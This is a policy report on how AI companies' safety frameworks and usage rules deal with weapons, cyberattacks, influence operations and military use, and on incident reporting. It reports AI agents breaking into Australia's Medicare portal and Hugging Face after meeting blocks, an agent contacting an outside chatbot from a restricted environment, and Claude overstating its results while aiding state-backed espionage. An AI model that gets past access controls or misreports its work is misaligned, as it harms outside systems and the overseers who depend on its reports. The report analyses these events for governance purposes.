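- People would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to undo it.

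OpenAI's threshold has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of engineering or making a biological threat without human help.

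OpenAI's staff then test the model on five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. For example, they check whether it can solve problems that come up in the laboratory. They use a version that almost never refuses, to learn how much the model could help an attacker who got around its refusals. They start with automated tests. If these are inconclusive, OpenAI can bring in outside experts or commission laboratory studies. It treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

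The results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group considers all the evidence, not just test scores, to decide whether the model has reached the High level. If the group concludes that it has, staff must explain the ways an attacker could use the model and match each one with a safeguard, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring users for suspicious activity or restricting access to people they trust. They must also protect the model's weights against theft.

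The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

This is a sensible way to decide whether the public should have a model that knows a lot about viruses. It is less suited to deciding whether a government laboratory should get a version with fewer refusals. The harm described in OpenAI's threat model is terrorism by non-state actors, and the company could argue that the laboratory's staff are trustworthy and therefore unlikely to cause it. OpenAI could then complete every step without asking whether the laboratory's own government might use the results for a weapon.

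### Has OpenAI replaced its framework?

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

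On 18 August OpenAI announced its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

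OpenAI has since applied the old framework. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools, the model can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for safer training. On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described its current safeguards. But by early December 2026 OpenAI had not published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework, so version 2 still applies.

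In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. The August announcement gives little reason to expect that the new version will cover more risks to international security. OpenAI describes the rewrite as a way to combine monitoring, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and computer security, and it doesn't mention military use or state customers.

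### What eight frameworks cover

The table compares the current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the 2025 versions of five others: Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, and the *Frontier AI Safety Framework* of the Emirati company G42. The companies may have extended these five since then. "Yes" means a company sets a threshold or a comparable test for the risk.

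| Risk | Anthropic, v3.4, July 2026 | OpenAI, v2, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, v3.1, April 2026 | Meta, v1.1, February 2025 | Microsoft, February 2025 | Amazon, February 2025 | xAI, August 2025 | G42, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological; nuclear and radiological under research | Yes | Chemical and biological | Yes | Yes | Mainly chemical and biological | Biological |
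| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Influence operations | No | No; removed in 2025 | Yes, exploratory | No | No | No | No | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Self-improvement; other aspects under research | Yes | No | Advanced autonomy | Automated AI research | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapons | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Military targeting | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
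| Escalation between states | Mentioned, not tested | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Some companies cover more risks in separate documents that they write to comply with the law. For instance, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company covers them in its compliance framework for California. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is meant to satisfy both California's law and the EU's code of practice. It uses roughly the same bar for harm as California's law, which is much lower than the bar of thousands of deaths or injuries in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

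The label "CBRN" can also suggest broader testing than a company does. OpenAI used to track nuclear and radiological risks but moved them to a research category in 2025. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that anyone building a weapon would still need fissile material and specialized equipment. The need for material and equipment is a good reason to worry less about terrorists using a chatbot, but a weaker reason to worry less about a state that already enriches uranium and is short of experienced weapons designers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists all four kinds of CBRN risk but defines its upper tiers only in terms of chemical and biological threats.

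### Why escalation and military use are missing

Anthropic comes closest to setting a threshold for structural risks such as arms races. One of its four thresholds is for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic is concerned about fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, and it names weapons development, energy, robotics and AI as examples.

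For now, however, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. It will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its own research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic chose this focus because current models are probably strongest in AI research, because it can assess that field more easily than others, and because faster AI research could bring all the other dangers closer. But a model could transform missile design without crossing the threshold.

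Military risks are absent elsewhere partly because of how companies choose what to track. Suppose two nuclear powers use AI to interpret radar signals and advise their commanders. Each side responds faster, so the other has less time to check whether a warning is real. This risk meets some of OpenAI's five criteria, because it is plausible, the harm could be enormous, and nobody could undo a nuclear exchange.

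The risk is less clearly net new, since a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack in 1983, long before frontier AI. The greatest difficulty is measuring the risk. OpenAI can test whether a model helps someone grow a pathogen, but no test of a single model shows how two governments will react to each other in a crisis.

That is a fair reason not to set a numerical threshold, but OpenAI has a research category for serious risks that it can't yet measure well. The category currently includes nuclear weapons and models that deliberately underperform in safety tests. OpenAI could add escalation without claiming to know how to test for it.

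Autonomous weapons and targeting raise a different problem, because armed forces already use software to find targets. A language model that makes this faster may therefore not count as creating a new kind of harm. Most companies deal with weapons in their usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model, rather than in their safety frameworks, which are for deciding whether to make the model available at all.

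### Do the frameworks treat influence operations as a priority?

Every company framework in the table has at least one threshold for misuse, usually for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Only Google DeepMind has one for influence operations, and the company calls it exploratory. Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI write that all the frameworks treat misuse, including influence operations, as a priority. They are right about misuse in general, but what they write about influence operations fits the companies' usage policies and abuse investigations much better than the frameworks.

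OpenAI had a threshold for persuasion until April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it made the change because persuasion risks didn't meet its definition of severe harm and many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would instead rely on its rules against political manipulation and on investigations of accounts that might be running influence campaigns.

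To run a successful influence campaign, a foreign intelligence service needs not only good writing but also fake accounts, an audience and a story that people want to believe. OpenAI can sometimes spot such a campaign by watching how its customers use the model, which no test before release could do. But the Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for persuasive ability, so it never requires OpenAI to delay a model because of that ability.

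OpenAI added harmful manipulation back to its documents in 2026, apparently because of EU law. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to assess this risk, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy the code, covers influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation and says its approach is still exploratory. It estimates the likelihood and severity of cyber, CBRN and loss-of-control risks but is still developing a way to assess manipulation, which it still prefers to monitor after release.

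In September 2025, Google DeepMind announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). In March 2026, it described a way it had developed to test for such manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2026). The researchers measured participants' attitudes and randomly assigned each person to a group. One group received information without AI, while the others used a model. The researchers varied whether they explicitly steered the model toward manipulation, then measured whether participants' attitudes and behaviour had changed.

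So companies can test persuasion before release. The experiment can compare models and show whether a new one is more manipulative than the last, but not what would happen if a government ran thousands of accounts for months before an election in another country. SIPRI's small group of experts was more worried about political uses of AI than about any other kind of misuse, but seven of the eight frameworks set no threshold for those uses.

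### Who is the attacker?

OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons is about terrorism by non-state actors. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons similarly refers to individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind's CBRN thresholds are for attackers with low to medium resources, according to the GovAI researcher who reviewed version 3.1 of its framework.

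There are good reasons to start with novices. A model may help a novice far more than it helps a government scientist who already has a laboratory, colleagues and decades of classified research. Companies can also do more about novices, because novices depend on the public version of the model. There are also many novices, and the threat of retaliation would not deter some of them.

But some states have capabilities between those of a lone novice and a major military power. A government might have money, chemists and secure buildings but lack the few specialists who know how to turn a toxic substance into a usable weapon. A model that could do those specialists' work might shorten the government's weapons programme by years. The government could also protect the programme from police and inspectors, which few terrorist groups can do.

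Companies' cyber thresholds can more easily apply to states. OpenAI's Critical level includes attacks on military or industrial systems, and it doesn't say that the attacker must be a private group. Anthropic mentions states directly in its recommendations for models that automate research. It thinks developers of such models should be able to show that even users backed by top-tier states would not become much more likely to cause catastrophic harm. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it unilaterally.

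### What happened to Anthropic's state-programme threshold?

Anthropic tried to cover the gap between terrorists and major powers in version 2.1 of its policy, on 31 March 2025. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop CBRN weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Few other frameworks have identified a state's weapons programme so clearly as the danger.

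Version 3.4 no longer includes the threshold. The phrase about state programmes appears only in the changelog entry for the 2025 update. The nearest current threshold is for new chemical and biological weapons, and it describes the attacker as a "well-resourced team". Anthropic gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. It last revised this threshold in May 2026, in version 3.3, and said it wanted to "better track the threat model of concern".

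A state programme could still count as a well-resourced team, so Anthropic hasn't excluded states. But unlike the old threshold, the new one covers only chemical and biological weapons, so help with a nuclear programme would not cross it. The model must also be able to replace scarce experts, whereas substantial help was enough under the old wording.

The third difference is the size of the harm. The new threshold is for weapons that could cause events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. A government could use a model to make a new nerve agent to use against rebels in one province. The weapon would violate the treaty that bans chemical weapons and might kill hundreds of people, but it would probably fall below this threshold. The threshold for known weapons would not clearly apply either, since the agent is new and the government's chemists have more than basic training.

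Anthropic removed the plainest reference to states from its thresholds without explaining why in its short changelog entries. The revision can be defended, since "moderately resourced" was vague and Anthropic may be better able to test whether a model can do an expert's job than whether it would help an unnamed country. The company also plans to study the most worrying routes to such weapons and share its findings with policymakers.

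### What if the attacker is the developer's own government?

None of the eight frameworks considers this case. Governments appear in them mostly as advisers or as bodies that need protection. OpenAI would consult US agencies about nuclear risks. Google DeepMind may involve governments in its assessments where it thinks this is appropriate. Anthropic warns that a misaligned AI system, one with goals its developers didn't intend, might someday carry out sabotage from inside a government.

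The frameworks don't exempt a company's own government by name. Google DeepMind defines misuse as "threat actors" causing harm with its models, and a strict reader could apply that phrase to any government. But in practice, a company would find it hard to treat its own government as a threat actor. The government may be a major customer, and it can regulate the company or restrict its exports. It also has classified information that might justify an operation, and the company can't check that information.

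At the most advanced threshold in its framework, Anthropic recommends strong controls on the ability of employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the usage policy. A framework can therefore treat a person with legitimate authority as a possible source of catastrophic harm. Anthropic could apply the same idea to a government customer, for example by asking what would happen if officials used a model to plan an unlawful attack.

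A company could describe the risk without claiming a veto over every operation, as it already does for other dangers when it publishes a threat model and explains which safeguards would help. This would address the strongest objection, which is that companies shouldn't set themselves up as judges of foreign policy because their safety staff, unlike elected governments, don't answer to voters and courts.

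### Are company frameworks replacing defence safety standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which often criticizes the AI industry, argue that AI companies and safety organizations have replaced established safety methods with poorly defined alternatives. They call this "safety revisionism". In their view, talk of an arms race and of speculative threats to humanity's survival has helped justify using AI in the military under lower safety and security standards.

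Engineers who work on nuclear plants, aircraft and weapons use assurance methods. They define what a system is for, work out how it could fail and how often, and collect evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable for that use. Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet a similar standard. They also argue that society, not companies alone, should decide democratically how much danger to human life is acceptable.

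Suppose an army uses a language model to describe drone footage, and the model calls a bus full of civilians a troop transport. The army needs to know how often the model makes such mistakes in poor light, with unfamiliar vehicles and when an enemy is trying to deceive it, and whether a tired analyst would notice them. Tests of the model's knowledge about viruses or its hacking skills would not measure this.

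The two approaches also define serious harm differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers death or grave injury to thousands of people. The US military's main system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, puts a hazard that could kill one person in its worst severity category, "catastrophic". Engineers then consider how likely the hazard is, and a designated official must sign off on the remaining risk. A strike on the bus could therefore be catastrophic under the military standard but fall far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

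Companies can reasonably reply that they wrote their frameworks for rare abilities that could cause a catastrophe, not to certify weapons. Anthropic says its policy is only one part of its approach to safety and is not designed to be comprehensive. OpenAI says its other safeguards address less severe harms. Armed forces also have their own rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires testing and, for some systems, approval by senior officials. A company would have little reason to cover drone footage in a framework about risks such as pandemics if the army already has a better procedure.

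This reply works better for a complete weapon that goes through a formal review than for a general-purpose model that officers use to summarize intelligence or suggest plans. Such a model may affect who is killed even though nobody classifies it as a weapon. An army can also buy an update much faster than engineers can collect evidence about it, and the new version may make different mistakes from the one they tested.

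Khlaaf and Myers West are therefore right that passing a company's safety tests doesn't make a model safe enough for military use. Their claim that company frameworks are displacing defence standards is harder to establish, because it depends on what armed forces ask for when they buy AI, which can't be learned from the frameworks. If a defence ministry accepts a company's biological and cyber tests as evidence that a model is safe and skips its own trials, the company's framework has displaced the military standard. If the ministry tests the model for the specific job, with the people who will use it, the framework and the standard can serve separate purposes.

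## How do companies detect and prevent misuse and accidents that cross borders?

Companies test their models before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests, check who their customers are and monitor what those customers do. These measures work best against outsiders who use a model on the company's servers. Even so, in several documented cases the company stepped in only after the harm had begun. Most of these measures stop working once people can download the model. Companies were also poorly prepared for accidents. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell the government.

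### Question-based tests and expert red-teaming

In the cheapest kind of test, a company gives a model questions with known answers and gets a score it can compare with those of other models. Researchers led by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, in April 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent.

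A score like that suggests a model could give useful advice in a laboratory. It doesn't show that a beginner with the model's help could grow a virus, which also takes equipment, materials and practice. And once every new model answers nearly all the questions correctly, the score no longer helps a company decide which model needs stronger safeguards.

In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days or weeks trying to get harmful help from a model, then report what they obtained and how much it would add to what an attacker could find elsewhere. Companies also use red-teamers to attack the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes how developers test each safeguard separately to find its weak points, then together to see how they perform in realistic conditions. Some companies also pay members of the public who find a way around a safeguard.

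Red-teamers can ask follow-up questions when a model gives a surprising answer, which isn't possible in an exam. But their findings depend on whom the company hires. Microbiologists, for example, are unlikely to notice that a model is good at imitating a foreign general's orders. A few experts working for a few weeks will also try far fewer things than millions of users will.

### Why nuclear tests need a government

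A company can hire virologists to judge its model's answers about viruses. It can't easily do the same for nuclear weapons, because US law treats information about their design as classified from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Most company employees don't know which details are sensitive, so they can't tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one. If a model's answer were correct, the test results might be classified.

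Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. In August 2025 Anthropic described a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, that the two had developed together. The NNSA provided a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than, say, nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on more than 300 artificial questions. The classifier flagged about 95 percent of the questions about weapons and none of the harmless ones.

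Anthropic then tried the classifier on real conversations. The classifier wrongly flagged some about events in the Middle East. A second automated check, which looked at conversations in groups, cleared them.

This arrangement lets a company use the government's knowledge without employing people who hold nuclear secrets. The results are encouraging but hard for outsiders to verify, since the list of warning signs isn't public. Engineers in a real weapons programme may also ask different questions from the artificial ones, such as questions about metals or electronics that don't mention a bomb. The NNSA runs the US nuclear arsenal, so the project can help the United States stop other countries' programmes but wasn't meant to examine the American one.

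### Training and output filters

A company can remove dangerous documents from a model's training text, so the model should contain less information about weapons. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this filtering can also remove information that vaccine researchers and network defenders need. The model may still infer some of the missing information from ordinary chemistry or biology, and a user can supply the rest by pasting documents into the conversation.

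Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests. They show a model examples of such requests with suitable refusals, and reward it for responding similarly to new ones. This works well when a user openly asks for help with a nerve agent. It is less reliable when the user gives a false but plausible reason for asking.

Companies add classifiers that read the user's messages and the model's answers and can block an answer before the user sees it. A stricter classifier stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate questions, such as those from chemistry students. Attackers may also try to avoid detection by splitting their work into requests that each look harmless.

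The forum says developers combine several of these layers because none is reliable alone. In mid-2025, it reported that developers relied more on safeguards added around a finished model than on attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from it.

### Identity checks and regional limits

Before a company gives someone an account, it can check their payment details, location and, for sensitive uses, identity documents. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to any company more than 50 percent owned by businesses from unsupported regions, wherever that company operates.

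Regional limits keep out millions of people who mean no harm, while an intelligence service can get around them through a front company, a reseller or a stolen account. Still, they make it somewhat harder for a foreign state to use a model at scale, and they give the company a clear reason to close an account when it learns who controls the account.

### Monitoring, bans and three documented cases

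Once people are using a model, automated systems look for suspicious activity and pass some of it to human investigators. The investigators may link several accounts to one group, close them and warn the victims. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) says the company also compares activity on its service with outside intelligence about known attackers. For smaller concerns, the company can ask users to log in again, reduce how much they can use the model or move them to a more restricted version.

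Anthropic detected one of the most serious known cases of state-linked misuse in September 2025, when it noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. It investigated for ten days and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool for espionage against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers had told Claude that they were security staff carrying out legitimate tests.

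Anthropic banned the accounts, warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities, but the hackers had already got into a small number of the targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, although Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's report, published that November, lacked the technical details other organizations would need to look for the same group. Monitoring limited the damage after the regional ban, the identity checks and Claude's training to refuse had all failed to prevent the misuse.

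The extortionists who used Claude to set their ransom demands did more harm before Anthropic stopped them. They stole data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic, which reported the case in August 2025, closed the accounts, built a new classifier to detect similar activity and shared information about the group with the authorities.

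In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a covert online campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become prime minister of Japan. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit reports about such operations, and OpenAI learned from them that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's investigators found matching posts online and banned the account. They also learned about a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government abroad.

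The refusal worked as OpenAI intended, but it didn't protect Takaichi from the campaign. OpenAI discovered what had happened largely because the user carelessly put internal reports into ChatGPT.

All three accounts come from the companies, which choose which cases to publish and can't count the ones they miss. The companies also see only what happens on their own services. Boulanin and colleagues describe the fake audio recording that spread just before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. The clip served Russian interests, but nobody firmly established that Russia was directly involved in making it. Monitoring by one AI company would not have helped if the makers had used another company's tool, or software running on their own computer.

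### How companies and governments share findings

When one company bans a group of hackers, the group can try a competitor. The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. A company can then look for the same accounts or fix a similar weakness before anyone uses it. The agreement doesn't help developers outside the forum, such as DeepSeek, and the public can't see how much the members share.

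OpenAI said in April 2026 that it wanted companies to share information faster through the forum or a similar body. It also wanted the US government to lead a centre where AI companies and cloud providers could exchange information about attacks in real time. The request suggests that existing channels were too slow for attacks that an AI system can carry out in hours.

Government AI institutes can test models before release and report weaknesses privately to the companies. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute sent the company more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

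The institutes also work together through an international network, which began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union, but not China. They have run the same tests on the same models in different languages and compared results. This helps countries with small institutes learn how to test, and it shows when a safeguard works in English but not in Swahili. But the members mostly exchange methods, and a government that receives a confidential warning about an unreleased model has no general duty to share it with the others.

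### Trusted access for cyber and biological defence

The people who protect a hospital's network and the people who want to attack it both need a model that can find security flaws. If a company blocks all requests to find flaws, it also blocks the defenders. Trusted access is meant to solve this problem by giving vetted users capabilities that the company withholds from the general public.

OpenAI's cyber scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has several tiers. The lowest is for ordinary users who want to make their own code safer, and the highest is for organizations that can protect many others. OpenAI considers who the applicants are, what they want to do, how well they protect their own systems and how much they could help other defenders. Users of the more powerful versions face stricter demands, which may include proving their identity, making legal declarations about how they will use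 the model, reporting abuse and accepting monitoring. OpenAI can move them to a lower tier or remove their access.

OpenAI rejects limiting such models to a very small number of partners. It argues that attackers will get similar tools anyway, so defenders should have them first. This argument is reasonable for criminals and their victims but harder to apply to governments, since an agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can either report it or keep it for an attack on another country. Vetting can establish that the user works for the agency, but the company would need good monitoring to learn what the agency did next.

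OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published on 8 July, lists the states the company had admitted to the cyber scheme in the previous month: Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands. OpenAI had also admitted EU institutions, including ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It describes a separate partnership with Britain on cyber defence and testing. All are US allies or allied institutions, which fits OpenAI's plan to extend the scheme to "trusted democratic allies and partners".

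OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology. In June 2026 it announced wider access to GPT-Rosalind, its biological research model, for selected US and allied government partners working on public health and biodefence. The July announcement doesn't name these partners or explain how OpenAI vets them. Outsiders therefore know less about this scheme than about the one for cyber defence, even though biological research can be just as hard to classify as defensive or offensive.

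### What happens when people can download the model

An open-weight model has weights that the developer has published so that anyone can run it. The developer cannot monitor or ban people who run the model themselves, and these users can leave out the developer's filters.

The model still has its training, but a skilled user can change that too. Developers sometimes try to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but the Frontier Model Forum reports that a little further training may restore it. Filtering dangerous text out before training appears to last longer. *Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 study by researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that small models trained this way resisted extensive efforts to teach them the missing biology. The models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them in the conversation.

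The most important safeguard is therefore the decision whether to publish. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and concluded that even this version didn't reach its High threshold. The test was useful, but OpenAI can't take the models back if someone later finds a better way to train them.

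OpenAI expects models with advanced hacking abilities to become available around the world almost regardless of what leading US companies do. If OpenAI is right, a company's safeguards mainly give defenders time to repair their systems.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Australia's public health insurance programme, Medicare, publishes statistics about its use on a website. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

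Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, puts the breach at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The OpenAI agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way into the Medicare portal, where it ran commands and collected internal files and statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met several blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

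The portal didn't contain patients' medical histories or bank details, and Albanese later called the direct effects minor. It is still unclear what the agent took. OpenAI first told Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed login credentials, but IT-Online, summarizing the company's later statement, listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved.

A test of the model's hacking skills might have shown that it could break into the portal, but not that a question about skin medicines would lead it to try. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express (*From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites, what recent AI agent incidents*) that companies should watch for agents that keep looking for another way in after a website denies them access. Live monitoring can catch accidents quickly. In another incident, disclosed on 20 September, OpenAI's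 system detected within 15 minutes that an agent had communicated with an outside chatbot from a restricted environment, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

### Who told the Australian government, and when?

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it was reviewing old training and evaluation runs. It had begun that review after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Information Age reports that the company's security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. OpenAI contacted Australia on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach.

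OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public address for reporting security problems. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinator did not learn about the incident until nine days after the email arrived. Australia was therefore responsible for part of the delay. Its systems had also failed to detect the break-in, so the government might never have known about it without OpenAI's email.

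OpenAI said it spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That might explain why the first message was incomplete, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI used a public inbox. OpenAI had a cyber defence partnership with Australia by early July. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice.

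### How OpenAI and Australia responded

Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and complained to Altman about the delay and the way OpenAI had reported it. OpenAI apologized four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said its agents had also collected information, some of it public, from three other Australian government sites. It cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned and gave its models stored copies of web pages instead. It also paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

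OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon promised to notify affected organizations immediately, even when OpenAI had only partial information. The company was also checking its agents' activity back to November 2025. There was some early evidence of improvement. *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (The News International) reports that the week before the hearing, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

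Places outside Australia were also affected. The Indian Express reported that by late September OpenAI had alerted "dozens" of institutions around the world, including the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Other companies have had similar accidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that Google's Gemini hacked several systems by guessing login details.

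The Australian government set up a task force and ordered a rapid review. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that don't quickly report cybersecurity incidents. The government is also considering making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm.

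It remains unclear whether OpenAI broke existing law. Australia prohibits unauthorized access to computers, and Marles said the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. But the federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics.

### Did any commitment require OpenAI to tell Australia?

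None of the main pledges requires companies to warn other countries affected by an incident. The White House commitments call for companies to share information about dangerous capabilities, and the Seoul commitments call for them to share some details with their home governments. The G7 code encourages companies to report incidents to governments and others, but it sets no deadline and doesn't specify which government to tell first. California's law requires companies to report incidents to the state, and the EU's AI Act requires them to report incidents to the European Commission.

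OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in parliament that the decision to notify Australia was up to them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a legal requirement. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company would have reported such a breach within days. That is a better standard than OpenAI met, but reporting would still have been Anthropic's choice.

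In mid-September, days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) says the framework gives priority to incidents that reveal something new about how models misbehave or how safeguards fail. These criteria are sensible for helping researchers but less helpful to a government, which needs to know about a break-in at one of its ministries even if researchers have seen many similar incidents.

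Australia's new rules are not yet in force. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review's third recommendation, which is to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. The government has gone further and says it will make reporting compulsory in legislation planned for 2027. Such a law would protect Australia but not a neighbouring country without one. The review's *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, also mentions Australia's work on common international standards for reporting AI safety incidents. Until countries agree on such standards, most governments will depend on companies to decide whether and when to tell them about incidents.

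## What do the published usage rules say about military use, and how have they changed?

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google relaxed their public rules on military use. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use, Meta exempted US security agencies from its ban, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish fairly detailed rules on weapons and surveillance, but both can make exceptions for governments. Google's rules for users of its generative AI don't mention weapons.

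### Google's pledge against weapons, 2018 to 2025

Google made its pledge after a revolt by its own staff. It had developed AI that analysed drone footage for the US military as part of a programme called Project Maven. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the partnership that April and dozens resigned the next month. In June, Google published a list of AI applications it would not design or deploy:

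- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that goes against international norms
- technologies whose aim conflicts with generally recognized principles of human rights and international law

The pledge always allowed some military work. Google said it would continue to help armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The words "principal purpose" also left some room for work closer to combat. The principal purpose of a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage is to label images, even if an army uses the labels to decide what to bomb.

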